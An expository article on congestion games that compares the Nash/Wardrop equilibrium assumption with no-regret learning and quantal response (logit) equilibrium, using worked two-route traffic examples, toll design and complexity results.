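# No-regret learning and quantal response as alternatives to Nash equilibrium in congestion games

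## What does the Nash assumption say about a congestion game?

In a congestion game, the cost of each shared resource depends on how many players use it. The standard example is road traffic, where the players are drivers, the resources are roads, and each driver picks a route, which is a set of roads. Another example is data packets crossing a telecommunication network. Economists, transport engineers and computer scientists use these games to predict how much delay a network will produce and how a new road or toll would change it. To do so, they must assume something about how players behave. They usually assume Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice.

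No-regret learning and quantal response equilibrium are two alternatives to the Nash assumption, both meant to require less. Under no-regret learning, players adapt over time and do about as well, on average, as if they had always chosen the best single option. Under quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

### Loads, delays and equilibrium

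Congestion games are either nonatomic, with a continuum of negligibly small players, or atomic, with finitely many players who each affect the load. Traffic models are mostly nonatomic. In *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) compare this to engineers treating a beam as continuous material instead of modelling each atom. They say that with thousands of drivers, the approximation loses little accuracy and makes the mathematics much easier.

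The load yᵣ on resource r is the total mass of players who use it, and the delay there, cᵣ(yᵣ), never falls as the load rises. A route's total delay is the sum of the delays along it. A flow is a Nash equilibrium if all used routes between the same two points have the same total delay and no unused route has a shorter one. In nonatomic routing, this is called a Wardrop equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, trace the name to a principle about journey times that Wardrop stated in 1952, and planners have used it ever since to evaluate roads, bridges and tolls.

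A single traveller has no mass, so switching routes does not change any load. Each traveller can therefore treat the delays as given and compare them. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014) prove that if players randomise independently, the resulting traffic split almost surely equals its expected value, so the equilibria are the same with and without randomisation.

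The social cost of a flow is the total delay over all players, excluding tolls: C = Σᵣ yᵣ·cᵣ(yᵣ). The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost.

### Two routes

Travellers of total mass 1 choose between route A, whose delay equals its share x of the traffic, and route B, whose delay is always 1/2. People on B have a reason to switch if x is below 1/2, because A is then quicker, and people on A have a reason to switch if x is above 1/2. The only split at which nobody has a reason to switch is x = 1/2, where everyone's delay is 1/2.

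Total delay at any split is x·x + (1 − x)·1/2 = x² − x/2 + 1/2, which equals 1/2 at the equilibrium x = 1/2. Its derivative, 2x − 1/2, is zero at x = 1/4, so total delay is lowest with a quarter of the traffic on A, where it is 1/16 − 1/8 + 1/2 = 7/16. The price of anarchy is therefore (1/2)/(7/16) = 8/7. With linear delays, it is at most 4/3 in any network. The best split is not an equilibrium, because drivers on B have a delay of 1/2 and could switch to A, where the delay is only 1/4.

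This logic leads to some odd predictions. Suppose an engineer widens A so that its delay is x/2. Drivers switch to A until x/2 = 1/2, which happens only when everyone is on A, so everyone's delay is still 1/2. Boyles and colleagues give a similar example with 30 vehicles, in which improving the only congested link leaves every journey at 50 minutes. They also give a version of Braess's paradox, where a new road raises every driver's travel time from 83 to 92. These are predictions about what drivers will do after the change, so a planner who acts on them is relying heavily on the equilibrium assumption.

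### The potential function

On a real network nobody can find the equilibrium by inspecting two routes. What makes the nonatomic game manageable is a single function whose lowest point is the equilibrium:

Φ = Σᵣ ∫ cᵣ(u) du, with each integral running from 0 to the load yᵣ.

Game theorists call this function the potential, and transport researchers call it the Beckmann function. It goes back to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955).

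Suppose a tiny mass δ of travellers moves from route p to route q. On each resource that only q uses, the load rises by δ and the integral grows by δ times the current delay. On each resource that only p uses, the load and the integral fall in the same way. Resources on both routes do not change, so Φ changes by δ times (total delay on q − total delay on p). If p carries traffic and q has a lower delay, the move lowers Φ. No such move can exist at the minimum of Φ, so no used route has a higher delay than an alternative, which is the definition of equilibrium.

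The converse also holds, because Φ is convex. Delays never fall as load rises, so each integral is a convex function of the load, and so is Φ. At an equilibrium no small shift of traffic lowers Φ, and convexity makes any such point a global minimum.

In the two-route example, Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x)/2. Its derivative is x − 1/2, the difference between the two delays, so the minimum is at x = 1/2 as before. Φ equals 3/8 there, while the total delay is 1/2, and Φ does not measure anything a traveller experiences. Boyles and colleagues suggest thinking of Φ as potential energy, with each route pushing travellers away with a force equal to its travel time. This is only an analogy, but it explains why selfish play goes wrong. Traffic settles where Φ is lowest, while the best outcome for society is where C is lowest.

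### The toll that closes the gap

In the example, a toll of 1/4 on A (in units of delay) is enough to produce the best split. Travellers now compare x + 1/4 with 1/2, and the two are equal at x = 1/4. At that split, the toll equals the total delay that each extra unit of traffic on A adds for the people already there. The delay on A rises at rate 1 with traffic, and all x people on it suffer the increase, so their total delay rises at rate x, which is 1/4 at the best split.

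The same reasoning works on any nonatomic network. The contribution of resource r to social cost is y·c(y), whose derivative is c(y) + y·c′(y). The newcomer experiences the c(y) part and ignores the rest. A marginal-cost toll charges for the rest:

τ(y) = y·c′(y).

With this toll in place, the integrand in the potential becomes c(u) + u·c′(u), which is the derivative of u·c(u), so each integral equals y·c(y). The potential of the tolled game is therefore the social cost of the original game, and selfish travellers who minimise the potential also minimise the social cost. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds the condition that y·c′(y) must not fall as the load grows, which keeps the tolled potential convex.

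The designer can use the formula to set a responsive toll, which changes with the current load (here, a toll of x on A), or fix the toll at its value in the optimum (here, 1/4). Nash play gives the same flow either way in the example. No traveller is better off before the toll revenue is used. People on A bear 1/4 in delay and 1/4 in toll, and people on B still have a delay of 1/2. A quarter of the travellers pay 1/4 each, so the revenue is 1/16, equal to the saving in total delay. Who gains therefore depends on how the revenue is used.

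This calculation assumes that travellers respond to the toll by making x + 1/4 equal to 1/2. If they respond differently, it gives no reason to think that 1/4 is the right toll.

### Three assumptions in one

Boyles and colleagues derive equilibrium from the assumptions that each driver wants the path with the least travel time and knows the travel times perfectly. They call the equilibrium principle a corollary of these two assumptions. But they also describe drivers leaving the slower route until the travel times match, and they assume that this process finishes, which is an assumption about the system rather than about any driver. The two-route example shows how each of the three assumptions can fail separately.

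Nash equilibrium assumes that travellers minimise their costs exactly. With 45% of travellers on A, the delays are 0.45 on A and 0.5 on B. This is not an equilibrium, because anyone on B could save 0.05 by switching and therefore would. If travellers ignore savings that small, which transport researchers call bounded rationality, any split between 45% and 55% on A can persist, and total delay can be anything from 0.4775 to 0.5275. Boyles and colleagues report that bounded rationality can explain why, when a closed road reopens, some drivers stay on the route they took up during the closure, while exact minimisation cannot. The drawback is that the model then predicts a range of outcomes instead of one.

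**Correct beliefs about others.** Suppose every traveller chooses the route they expect to have the lowest delay, but they all expect only a quarter of the traffic to take A. Everyone then takes A, and the delay is 1. The travellers reasoned correctly from a wrong forecast of what the others would do, and Nash equilibrium excludes wrong forecasts by definition. Assuming correct forecasts is more plausible for commuters than it sounds, because they drive the same roads every day and need to know only the delays, not who is travelling where. Boyles and colleagues defend perfect knowledge on these grounds, but concede that it would be a poor assumption for tourist traffic around a national park.

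The Nash assumption treats the system as already settled. Suppose instead that travellers know yesterday's delays exactly and today choose whichever route was quicker. After a day with everyone on A (delay 1), they all take B (delay 1/2). A was empty that day and would have been quicker, so they all go back to it the next day. The average delay over this cycle is 3/4, which is 50% higher than at equilibrium, and it never improves. Any starting point other than an exactly even split leads to the same cycle.

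Researchers differ on how much weight to give this last assumption. Correa and Stier-Moses describe equilibrium as a steady state that follows a transient phase of adjustment. Cui and colleagues call it the only stable state of the system, and on that basis assume that their toll designer observes only equilibria. Krichene and colleagues object that the equilibrium of a one-shot game does not model how players reach it. The cycle above supports their objection, because it shows that traffic may never reach a state that nobody wants to leave. Whether it does depends on how people adjust.

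### Why the assumption is convenient in nonatomic games

An equilibrium always exists if delays are continuous in the load. If they also strictly increase, the equilibrium load on every link is unique. Where some delays are flat, as on route B, Correa and Stier-Moses note that the loads may vary between equilibria but the delay on each link does not. (In the two-route case the loads are unique anyway, because A's delay strictly increases and whoever is not on A is on B.)

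Equilibrium traffic on each link is unique, but traffic on each route need not be. A network usually has far more routes than links, and different route choices can add up to the same link loads. In one example from Boyles and colleagues, flows of 20, 10, 20 and 10 on four routes and flows of 30, 0, 10 and 20 are both equilibria, with identical traffic on every link and therefore the same total delay. The Nash assumption therefore does not determine whose journeys pass through a given neighbourhood.

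The equilibrium is also easy to compute, since minimising a convex function is well understood. The traditional algorithm, Frank–Wolfe, finds the quickest routes at the current delays, shifts part of the traffic to them, and repeats. Correa and Stier-Moses report that most commercial traffic software uses it, even though it converges slowly.

Existence, uniqueness and speed make equilibrium a usable prediction, but they are not evidence that travellers behave as it predicts. The potential does offer some behavioural support. Whenever a small group moves to a quicker route, Φ falls, so gradual self-interested adjustment leads towards the equilibrium without anyone intending it. The daily cycle persists only because everyone moves at once. Φ is 1/2 whether all traffic is on A or all of it is on B, and each day the travellers jump past the split where Φ reaches its minimum of 3/8.

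### Atomic games

Rosenthal (1973) proved in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* that every congestion game with finitely many players still has at least one equilibrium without randomisation. The potential is now a sum, Φ = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)], where nᵣ players use resource r. When one player switches, Φ changes by exactly the change in that player's cost. These equilibria are therefore the local minima of Φ, the states where no single player's switch lowers Φ, and a game may have many of them.

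Suppose four travellers, each a quarter of the traffic, face the same two routes. If k of them take A, its delay is k/4, while B's delay is 1/2. Nobody on A wants to leave if k/4 ≤ 1/2, and nobody on B wants to switch if (k + 1)/4 ≥ 1/2, so k can be 1 or 2. There are 4 ways to choose one traveller for A and 6 ways to choose two, which gives 10 equilibria. The average delay is 7/16, the optimum, when one traveller takes A, and 1/2 when two do. The Nash assumption therefore no longer determines the average delay.

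The toll of 1/4 is also less useful here. With the toll, k can be 0 or 1 in equilibrium, and at k = 0 the average delay is 1/2, so the worst equilibrium is as bad as it was without a toll. A charge recomputed for four discrete travellers would do better, but Cui and colleagues note that in atomic games generally the marginal-cost mechanism can no longer improve efficiency. The difficulty shrinks as the number of travellers increases. For n equal travellers, the equilibrium share on A lies between 1/2 − 1/n and 1/2, and Correa and Stier-Moses cite a general result that atomic equilibria converge to the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

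Finding an atomic equilibrium can also be hard. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, gave an efficient algorithm for network games in which all players share the same origin and destination, but proved that the general problem is PLS-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of problems that ask for a local optimum when single improving steps are easy to find. The problem remains hard on networks with linear delays, according to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), and players who improve one at a time can need exponentially many steps. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding any equilibrium, even one in randomised strategies, is complete for the class of problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD, the class that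 captures fixed-point computation. They argue that if a purpose-built algorithm cannot find an equilibrium, it is hard to see why selfish players acting separately should.

How widely that conclusion applies depends on how exact the equilibrium has to be. Skopalik and Vöcking, in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that the problem stays PLS-complete even if players switch only when doing so would cut their cost by at least a given factor. However, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria approximate to within a constant factor, under mild restrictions on the game, and *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) presents the hard instances as fragile.

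An absolute tolerance is easier still. Suppose n players share F resources, each with a delay between 0 and 1. Players move one at a time, and only when moving saves them at least ε. Every move lowers Φ by at least ε, and Φ starts no higher than nF, so they stop after at most nF/ε moves. The hardness results are therefore a weaker objection than they first appear if drivers do not care about a few seconds. The more serious problem is that a game can have many equilibria, and a tolerance makes this worse.

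### What the alternatives give up

No-regret learning drops the assumptions that players have correct beliefs and that the system has settled. Players don't need to predict one another's choices, and traffic may keep changing. The model keeps only a weaker form of delay minimisation, which requires that no single route would have given a player a noticeably lower average delay in hindsight. Quantal response equilibrium drops exact minimisation but keeps correct beliefs and a settled system. Its players make errors, usually modelled with the logit formula, but they respond to the true delays that everyone's errors produce.

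## What does no-regret learning assume about players?

No-regret learning assumes that, in the long run, players do about as well as if they had always taken the best single route. It doesn't specify how they achieve this, which may be by calculation, habit or luck. Hannan proved in 1957 that simple rules can guarantee this result however the other players behave.

### External and swap regret

Let cᵗ(a) be the cost of option a on day t, and aᵗ the option the player chose that day. After T days, the player's external regret (or simply regret) is

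Regret = (1/T) Σₜ cᵗ(aᵗ) − minₐ (1/T) Σₜ cᵗ(a).

The first term is the player's average cost, and the second is the average cost of the best single option in hindsight. A player has no regret if the difference tends to zero or below as T grows.

In the daily cycle described earlier, where all the traffic alternates between A and B, the average delay was 3/4. A player who stayed on B would have had a delay of 1/2 every day, and one who stayed on A would have had delays of 1 and 0 in turn, which also average 1/2. Everyone's regret therefore stays at 1/4, so no-regret learning rules this cycle out.

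Now suppose A carries 30% of the traffic on odd days and 70% on even days. Both routes have an average delay of 0.5, so the 30% of travellers who always take A and the 30% who always take B have zero regret. The other 40% take B on odd days and A on even days. Their delays alternate between 0.5 and 0.7, averaging 0.6, so their regret is 0.1. A single traveller who did the opposite would have delays of 0.3 and 0.5, and a regret of −0.1.

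Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much the player would have saved by consistently replacing each option with some other one:

Swap regret = max over f of (1/T) Σₜ [cᵗ(aᵗ) − cᵗ(f(aᵗ))],

where f assigns a replacement to every option and may leave some unchanged. The 40% who switch could have replaced A with B and B with A. That would have saved 0.2 every day, so their swap regret is 0.2, twice their external regret. Swap regret is never lower than external regret, because f may send every option to the same replacement. With only two options it is never more than twice as high (or it is zero, if external regret is negative), and the two vanish together. The distinction therefore matters only when some player has at least three options.

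Both measures hold everyone else's choices fixed. In a nonatomic game this introduces no error on any given day, because one traveller's choice doesn't affect delays. In a small game, however, other players might have reacted later to a different choice, and neither measure accounts for that.

### Why one day proves nothing

The travellers who always take A have zero regret, yet on every even day they could have saved 0.2 by taking B. An observer who saw only an even day would call them irrational. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, point out that low regret allows an occasional bad route, and that players who see only their own delays have to try bad routes to learn about them. A single good day doesn't show that a player has low regret either, since someone who picks routes by coin toss will often pick the quicker one.

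A no-regret rule has to work against any sequence of costs, including one an opponent designs to defeat it. Blum and colleagues' results require only that drivers have low regret on the traffic that actually occurred, so drivers don't need to follow such a rule.

No deterministic rule can meet the stronger requirement, as Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the player's next choice and make that option cost 1 and every other option cost 0. The player then incurs a cost of 1 every day. At least one option was chosen on no more than half of the days, so always choosing it would have cost at most 1/2 per day on average. The player's average regret therefore never falls below 1/2.

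This can happen without an opponent. Suppose all travellers take whichever route has the lower average delay so far, a rule called follow the leader. After a day on A and a day on B, the two averages are equal. If everyone breaks ties the same way, the traffic returns to the daily cycle, which has a regret of 1/4. Rules with a no-regret guarantee avoid this by randomising and by changing the probabilities gradually.

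### What players need to observe

Players do not need to know the delay functions, the number of other drivers or how those drivers choose. They do need some feedback, and the literature distinguishes three amounts of it:

- Under full feedback, the player learns the day's delay on every road, including roads they did not take. A driver who checks a traffic map each evening comes close to this.
- Under semi-bandit feedback, the player learns the delay on each road they drove. This also tells them something about other routes that share those roads.
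- Under bandit feedback, the player learns only how long the whole journey took.

Less feedback makes learning slower but does not prevent it. A player with bandit feedback can estimate the missing delays by dividing each delay they experience by the probability of choosing that route. Suppose a traveller takes route B with probability 0.2, and its delay is 0.5. They record 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B on days when they take it and 0 on days when they take A. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, the true delay. The estimates are noisy for routes the traveller rarely takes, so the learning rule has to give every route some minimum probability.

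For k options with costs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives a regret bound of 2√(ln k / T) under full feedback. The best bandit bound he quotes is 2.63√(k ln k / T). With 100 routes, the bandit bound takes about 170 times as many days to fall to the same level.

A road network can have far more than 100 routes, which would make these bounds useless if the delays on different routes were unrelated. Some algorithms avoid this problem by using the fact that the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. For a network of m roads, each with a delay of at most 1, and routes with a total delay of at most n, Blum and colleagues report that the number of days needed to reduce regret to ε grows as m·n·log n/ε² under full feedback, and as m³/ε² if players see only their total journey time. Both are polynomial, but on a city network the m³ term means a very large number of days.

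### Multiplicative weights on two routes

The best-known no-regret rule is multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge. A player starts with a probability for each option. After each day, they multiply each probability by e^(−η × cost) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The step size η sets how strongly they react to the latest costs.

Suppose every traveller in the two-route example starts by taking A with probability 0.8, has full feedback and uses this rule. Their probabilities stay identical, and the share of traffic on A equals the common probability x. The next day's share is

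x′ = x·e^(−ηx) / [x·e^(−ηx) + (1 − x)·e^(−η/2)].

With η = 1, the first days go as follows:

| Day | Share on A (= delay on A) | Delay on B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.5 | 0.8 × e^(−0.8) = 0.359 | 0.2 × e^(−0.5) = 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.5 | 0.748 × e^(−0.748) = 0.354 | 0.252 × e^(−0.5) = 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.5 | 0.698 × e^(−0.698) = 0.347 | 0.302 × e^(−0.5) = 0.183 |
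| 4 | 0.655 | 0.5 | | |

On day 2, for instance, the share is 0.359/(0.359 + 0.121) = 0.748. Only the difference between the delays matters. The odds of taking A start at 4 to 1, and the first update multiplies them by e^(−0.3) because A was slower by 0.3. The share would have fallen only to 0.795 with η = 0.1, but to 0.166 with η = 10, far past the equilibrium at 1/2. Whether such jumps die out or become lasting oscillation depends on both the game and the rule, which a later section discusses.

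The reason the rule keeps regret low is that a probability cannot exceed 1. Take any route r. If the player's expected cost on some day is higher than the cost of r, the probability of r rises. More exactly, for costs between 0 and 1, the logarithm of that probability rises by at least

η × (player's expected cost − cost of r) − η²/8,

where the last term comes from a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. Add this up over T days. If r started with probability p, its logarithm can rise by at most ln(1/p) in total. Dividing by ηT gives

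regret against r ≤ ln(1/p)/(ηT) + η/8.

With two routes, an even start and η = 0.2, regret is below 0.05 after 139 days. With η = 1, the second term alone is 1/8, and waiting longer does not reduce it. A player who wants a guarantee of vanishing regret must therefore use smaller steps over longer horizons, with η proportional to 1/√T. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of delays, so actual regret may be much lower. The η/8 term arises because the player moves in daily jumps. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) analyses the continuous-time version of the rule, in which this term disappears and total regret never exceeds a constant.

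### From low regret to correlated equilibrium

Suppose every player in an atomic game has low regret. Picking one of the T days at random and taking everyone's choices on that day gives a probability distribution over joint choices, called the empirical distribution of play. It records which choices occurred together as well as how often each player made each choice.

Under this distribution, a player's expected cost is simply their average cost over the T days. Their expected cost from committing to option a′, while the others keep to the drawn day, is the average cost of a′ in hindsight. So the statement that player i has no regret is the same as

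E[cᵢ(a)] ≤ E[cᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] for every fixed option a′,

where a is the joint choice and a₋ᵢ the choices of everyone except i. A distribution that satisfies this for all players is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If regret is small but positive, the inequality fails by at most that amount. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) puts it in this form: the average joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to the largest average regret of any player. As every player's regret vanishes, the empirical distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

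Vanishing swap regret leads in the same way to the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria are both usually explained with a mediator who draws a joint choice and privately tells each player their part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players would rather follow the mediator than commit in advance to one fixed option. In a correlated equilibrium, they still want to follow after hearing their own recommendation. Learners need no mediator because reacting to the same past can correlate their choices.

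Only the distribution of outcomes over the whole history has to approach the set of equilibria. Daily play may cycle forever, and the distribution may drift from one equilibrium to another. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors from Hartline, two players who keep best-responding to each other cycle through the same six outcomes forever. The uniform distribution over those outcomes is a correlated equilibrium.

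Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the players randomise independently.

A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each choose between two identical roads, and the delay on a road is the number of drivers on it. On 40% of days the first driver takes road 1 and the second takes road 2, and on another 40% they do the reverse. They both take road 1 on 10% of days and road 2 on the remaining 10%. Each driver's average delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A driver who always took the same road would meet the other driver half of the time and average 1.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because each driver uses each road half of the time, and independent choices at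 those rates would make them meet on 50% of days instead of 20%.

The example also shows how many outcomes the weaker assumption allows. The drivers could choose the same road on any fraction of days from zero to a half, with those days split evenly between the roads, and still be in a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an average delay anywhere from 1 to 1.5. But the assumption is much easier to satisfy. Players can get close to this larger set of equilibria with a rule as simple as multiplicative weights, so the hardness results for atomic Nash equilibria do not carry over.

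### Dominated routes

An option is strictly dominated if some other option is better whatever everyone else does. Almost any account of sensible behaviour rules out such options, but the condition of having no external regret does not. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated choices. They concluded that knowing play converges to the set of these equilibria is often very little help in predicting what players will do.

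Their examples were general games. Piliouras and colleagues show that the additional structure of congestion games does not prevent the problem. In the example with two drivers, suppose each driver can add a pointless detour to either road at an extra cost of 0.3 (any cost between 0 and 1/2 works). Taking a road with the detour is strictly dominated by taking the same road without it. Now suppose the drivers take different roads every day, swap roads each day, and always add the detour. Each driver's daily cost is 1.3. A driver who committed to one road without the detour would meet the other driver on half of the days, for an average cost of 1.5. Each driver's average regret is therefore −0.2, even though the detour adds 0.3 to their cost every day.

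Drivers can take the detour and still have no external regret, because external regret compares their behaviour only with fixed routes. A driver who commits to one road avoids the detour but loses the coordination, which is worth more.

Piliouras and colleagues also construct a no-regret rule that produces this behaviour. Each driver follows a two-day script and checks that the day's costs match a stored list. If the costs ever differ from the list, the driver switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. The drivers need no information about each other's costs, and the rule keeps its no-regret guarantee against any opponent. Monnot and Piliouras had already used the same method to prove that no-regret rules can reach every coarse correlated equilibrium (*Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, 2017). An analyst who assumes only that players have no regret therefore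 cannot rule out any of these equilibria.

Commuters are unlikely to carry a script with a stored list of costs, and Piliouras and colleagues themselves describe their algorithms as adversarially selected. The objection shows that low regret alone does not imply sensible choices, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting that learners will take pointless detours. It also depends on each driver having a noticeable effect on the other. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that in nonatomic routing, low regret does push daily traffic towards equilibrium, at least when players adjust slowly enough.

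### Stronger regret or a named rule

One reply is to require low swap regret. In the detour example, dropping the detour from whichever road the player chose saves 0.3 a day, so swap regret is 0.3. In general, if one option is always at least δ worse than another, a player with swap regret r chose it on at most a fraction r/δ of days. With r = 0.01 and δ = 0.3, that is one day in thirty.

Players can achieve low swap regret by combining several copies of an ordinary no-regret rule. Hartline describes this construction, which is due to Blum and Mansour. With k options, the player runs k copies, one for each option. Every day, each copy produces a set of probabilities. The player then finds probabilities α such that picking a copy according to α, and then an option according to that copy's probabilities, leads to each option with exactly the probability that α gives it. Copy a receives the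 day's costs multiplied by α's probability for option a, so its costs in effect cover the occasions when the player takes a. Because that copy has low regret, replacing a with any other option on those occasions would have saved little.

Guaranteeing low swap regret slows learning. The simple version multiplies the regret bound by k, and a refined version multiplies it by √k. This is a serious problem when the options are routes through a network, and in 2010 Blum and colleagues knew of no efficient method for routing problems. Newer algorithms avoid the dependence on k, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the target regret shrinks. Piliouras and colleagues examine proximal regret, a recent notion between external and swap regret, and find an equilibrium in which players still choose a strictly dominated option 20% of the time, so a requirement weaker than low swap regret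 may not be enough. Low swap regret also doesn't make play predictable from day to day. They give a game with six players and two options each in which swap regret vanishes quickly while the players' probabilities move chaotically, though only from perfectly symmetric starting points.

The other reply is to specify the rule players use. Under multiplicative weights, the ratio of the probability of choosing a road with the detour to that of choosing the same road without it is multiplied by e^(−0.3η) every day, whatever the other driver does. With η = 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, the ratio is about 0.0025 after 100 days. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove a similar result for two-player games and a broad class of rules that choose only options with positive regret. They argue that once a player's largest regret is below ε, any option with positive regret is within ε of the best reply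 to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated option cannot be that close when ε is small. They extend the analysis to exponential weights, which is outside this class.

Another family is mean-based rules, such as multiplicative weights. These rules rarely choose an option whose average past performance is clearly worse than the best option's. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) connects mean-based learners in two-player games to coarse correlated equilibria in which no player uses a weakly dominated option, where dominance is judged against the choices the opponent actually makes. But a strategic opponent can exploit mean-based rules.

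For traffic, naming a rule seems the more practical of the two replies. Low swap regret is difficult to achieve when drivers choose among many routes, and it is hard to believe that anyone would follow the scripted rule. But naming a rule gives up some of the generality that made the no-regret assumption attractive. The analyst now has to defend a claim about how drivers update their choices, including what they observe and how large their steps are, as well as a claim about how well they do on average.

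## What does quantal response equilibrium assume about players?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes, as Nash equilibrium does, that players have correct beliefs about how others will play, but it lets them sometimes choose worse options. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built it from statistical models that economists already used for individual decisions, such as a commuter's choice of route. They applied these models to games, where the payoff of each option also depends on what the other players choose.

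### Noisy choices, correct beliefs

A quantal response function turns a player's expected payoffs into choice probabilities, and an option's probability rises with its expected payoff. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the players' choice probabilities produce expected payoffs that lead them to choose with those same probabilities.

In the two-route example, QRE and Nash equilibrium make the same prediction. The delays are equal when half of the traffic takes A, so travellers have no reason to favour either route, however noisy their choices are. The predictions differ if B's delay is 1 instead of 1/2, while A's delay is still its share x of the traffic. A is then quicker unless everyone takes it, so at the Nash equilibrium everyone takes A.

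Let L(x) be the share of travellers who would choose A if they faced the delays that arise when a share x is on A. A QRE is a share x with L(x) = x. With noisy choices, L(0) is above 0 and L(1) is below 1. Since L is continuous, L(x) must equal x somewhere in between. McKelvey and Palfrey's existence proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this argument to any finite game. The theorem guarantees that any continuous map from the set of all choice probabilities into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The variant has only one QRE because L falls as A becomes more crowded.

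The assumption of correct beliefs affects the prediction. If travellers made errors but each thought that nobody else did, they would all expect a delay of 1 on A, see no difference between the routes and split evenly, so A's delay would actually be 1/2. QRE excludes this outcome because its players account for each other's errors. This can move the prediction far from Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, cite the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players each name an amount and the one who names less gets a bonus. The Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range, but for some versions of the game QRE puts almost all the probability near the top. Congestion has the opposite effect in the variant, because every traveller who strays onto B makes A quicker, which draws others back to A.

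### The logit formula

Most applications use the logit form. If dₚ is the total delay on route p, the share of travellers who choose it is

xₚ = e^(−λdₚ) / Σ_q e^(−λd_q),

where the sum runs over all available routes q. When λ = 0, every route gets the same share. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response, and the share of any route that is slower than the best one tends to zero. The precision λ is measured per unit of delay. With λ = 0.1 per minute, a route that is ten minutes slower than another attracts e^(−1), or about 37%, as many travellers.

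In the variant, the ratio of travellers on A to travellers on B must be e^(λ(1 − x)), so

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(1 − x).

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The share on A is 0.5 for λ = 0, 0.599 for λ = 1 and 0.837 for λ = 10, and it tends to 1 as λ goes to infinity. For λ = 1, 0.599/0.401 and e^0.401 are both about 1.49, as the equation requires.

McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as the errors vanish, logit QRE approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games this singles out one of them. For a given λ, however, an atomic game can have several QRE. The two drivers from earlier choose between two identical roads whose delay equals the number of drivers on them. With λ = 4, there is a QRE in which both drivers choose each road with probability 0.5. In another, the first driver takes road 1 with probability 0.979 and the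 second takes road 2 with probability 0.979. In a third, the drivers' roads are swapped.

### Stochastic user equilibrium

Transport researchers developed this model before game theorists did. In 1977, Daganzo and Sheffi defined stochastic user equilibrium as a flow in which travellers choose routes at random, with probabilities that depend on the delays the flow produces. With logit choice, stochastic user equilibrium is the logit QRE of a nonatomic routing game.

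Fisk showed in 1980 that this equilibrium, like the Wardrop equilibrium, minimises a single function. Qiao and Sun (2026), in *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution*, restate the result. For travellers of total mass 1 between one origin and one destination, the function is

Φ + (1/λ) Σₚ xₚ ln xₚ,

where Φ is the potential from before and 0·ln 0 counts as 0. The sum is the negative of the entropy, which is highest when travellers spread evenly over the routes. Moving a tiny mass δ from route p to route q changes the function by

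δ × [d_q + (1/λ) ln x_q − dₚ − (1/λ) ln xₚ].

At the minimum, no such move helps in either direction, so dₚ + (1/λ) ln xₚ has the same value on every route. Solving for xₚ gives a share proportional to e^(−λdₚ), which is the logit formula.

The new term is also why every route stays in use. As a route empties, the logarithm of its share falls towards minus infinity, so sending a few travellers there always lowers the function, however slow the route is. On a real network this is sometimes absurd, because the formula assigns some commuters to routes around the far side of the city. Modellers therefore usually restrict in advance which routes count as options.

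The minimum is unique because adding the strictly convex x ln x to the convex potential gives a strictly convex function, even where delays do not depend on traffic. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) proves uniqueness assuming only that delays are continuous and never fall as the load rises. The unique minimum determines the traffic on every route, while a Wardrop equilibrium often determines only the traffic on every link. Logit choice excludes one of the two equilibrium flows in the earlier example from Boyles and colleagues, the one that leaves a route empty. As λ goes to infinity, the stochastic user equilibrium tends to the Wardrop equilibrium with the highest entropy, according to *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (2024). Of the two flows in the example, the one that uses all four routes has the higher entropy.

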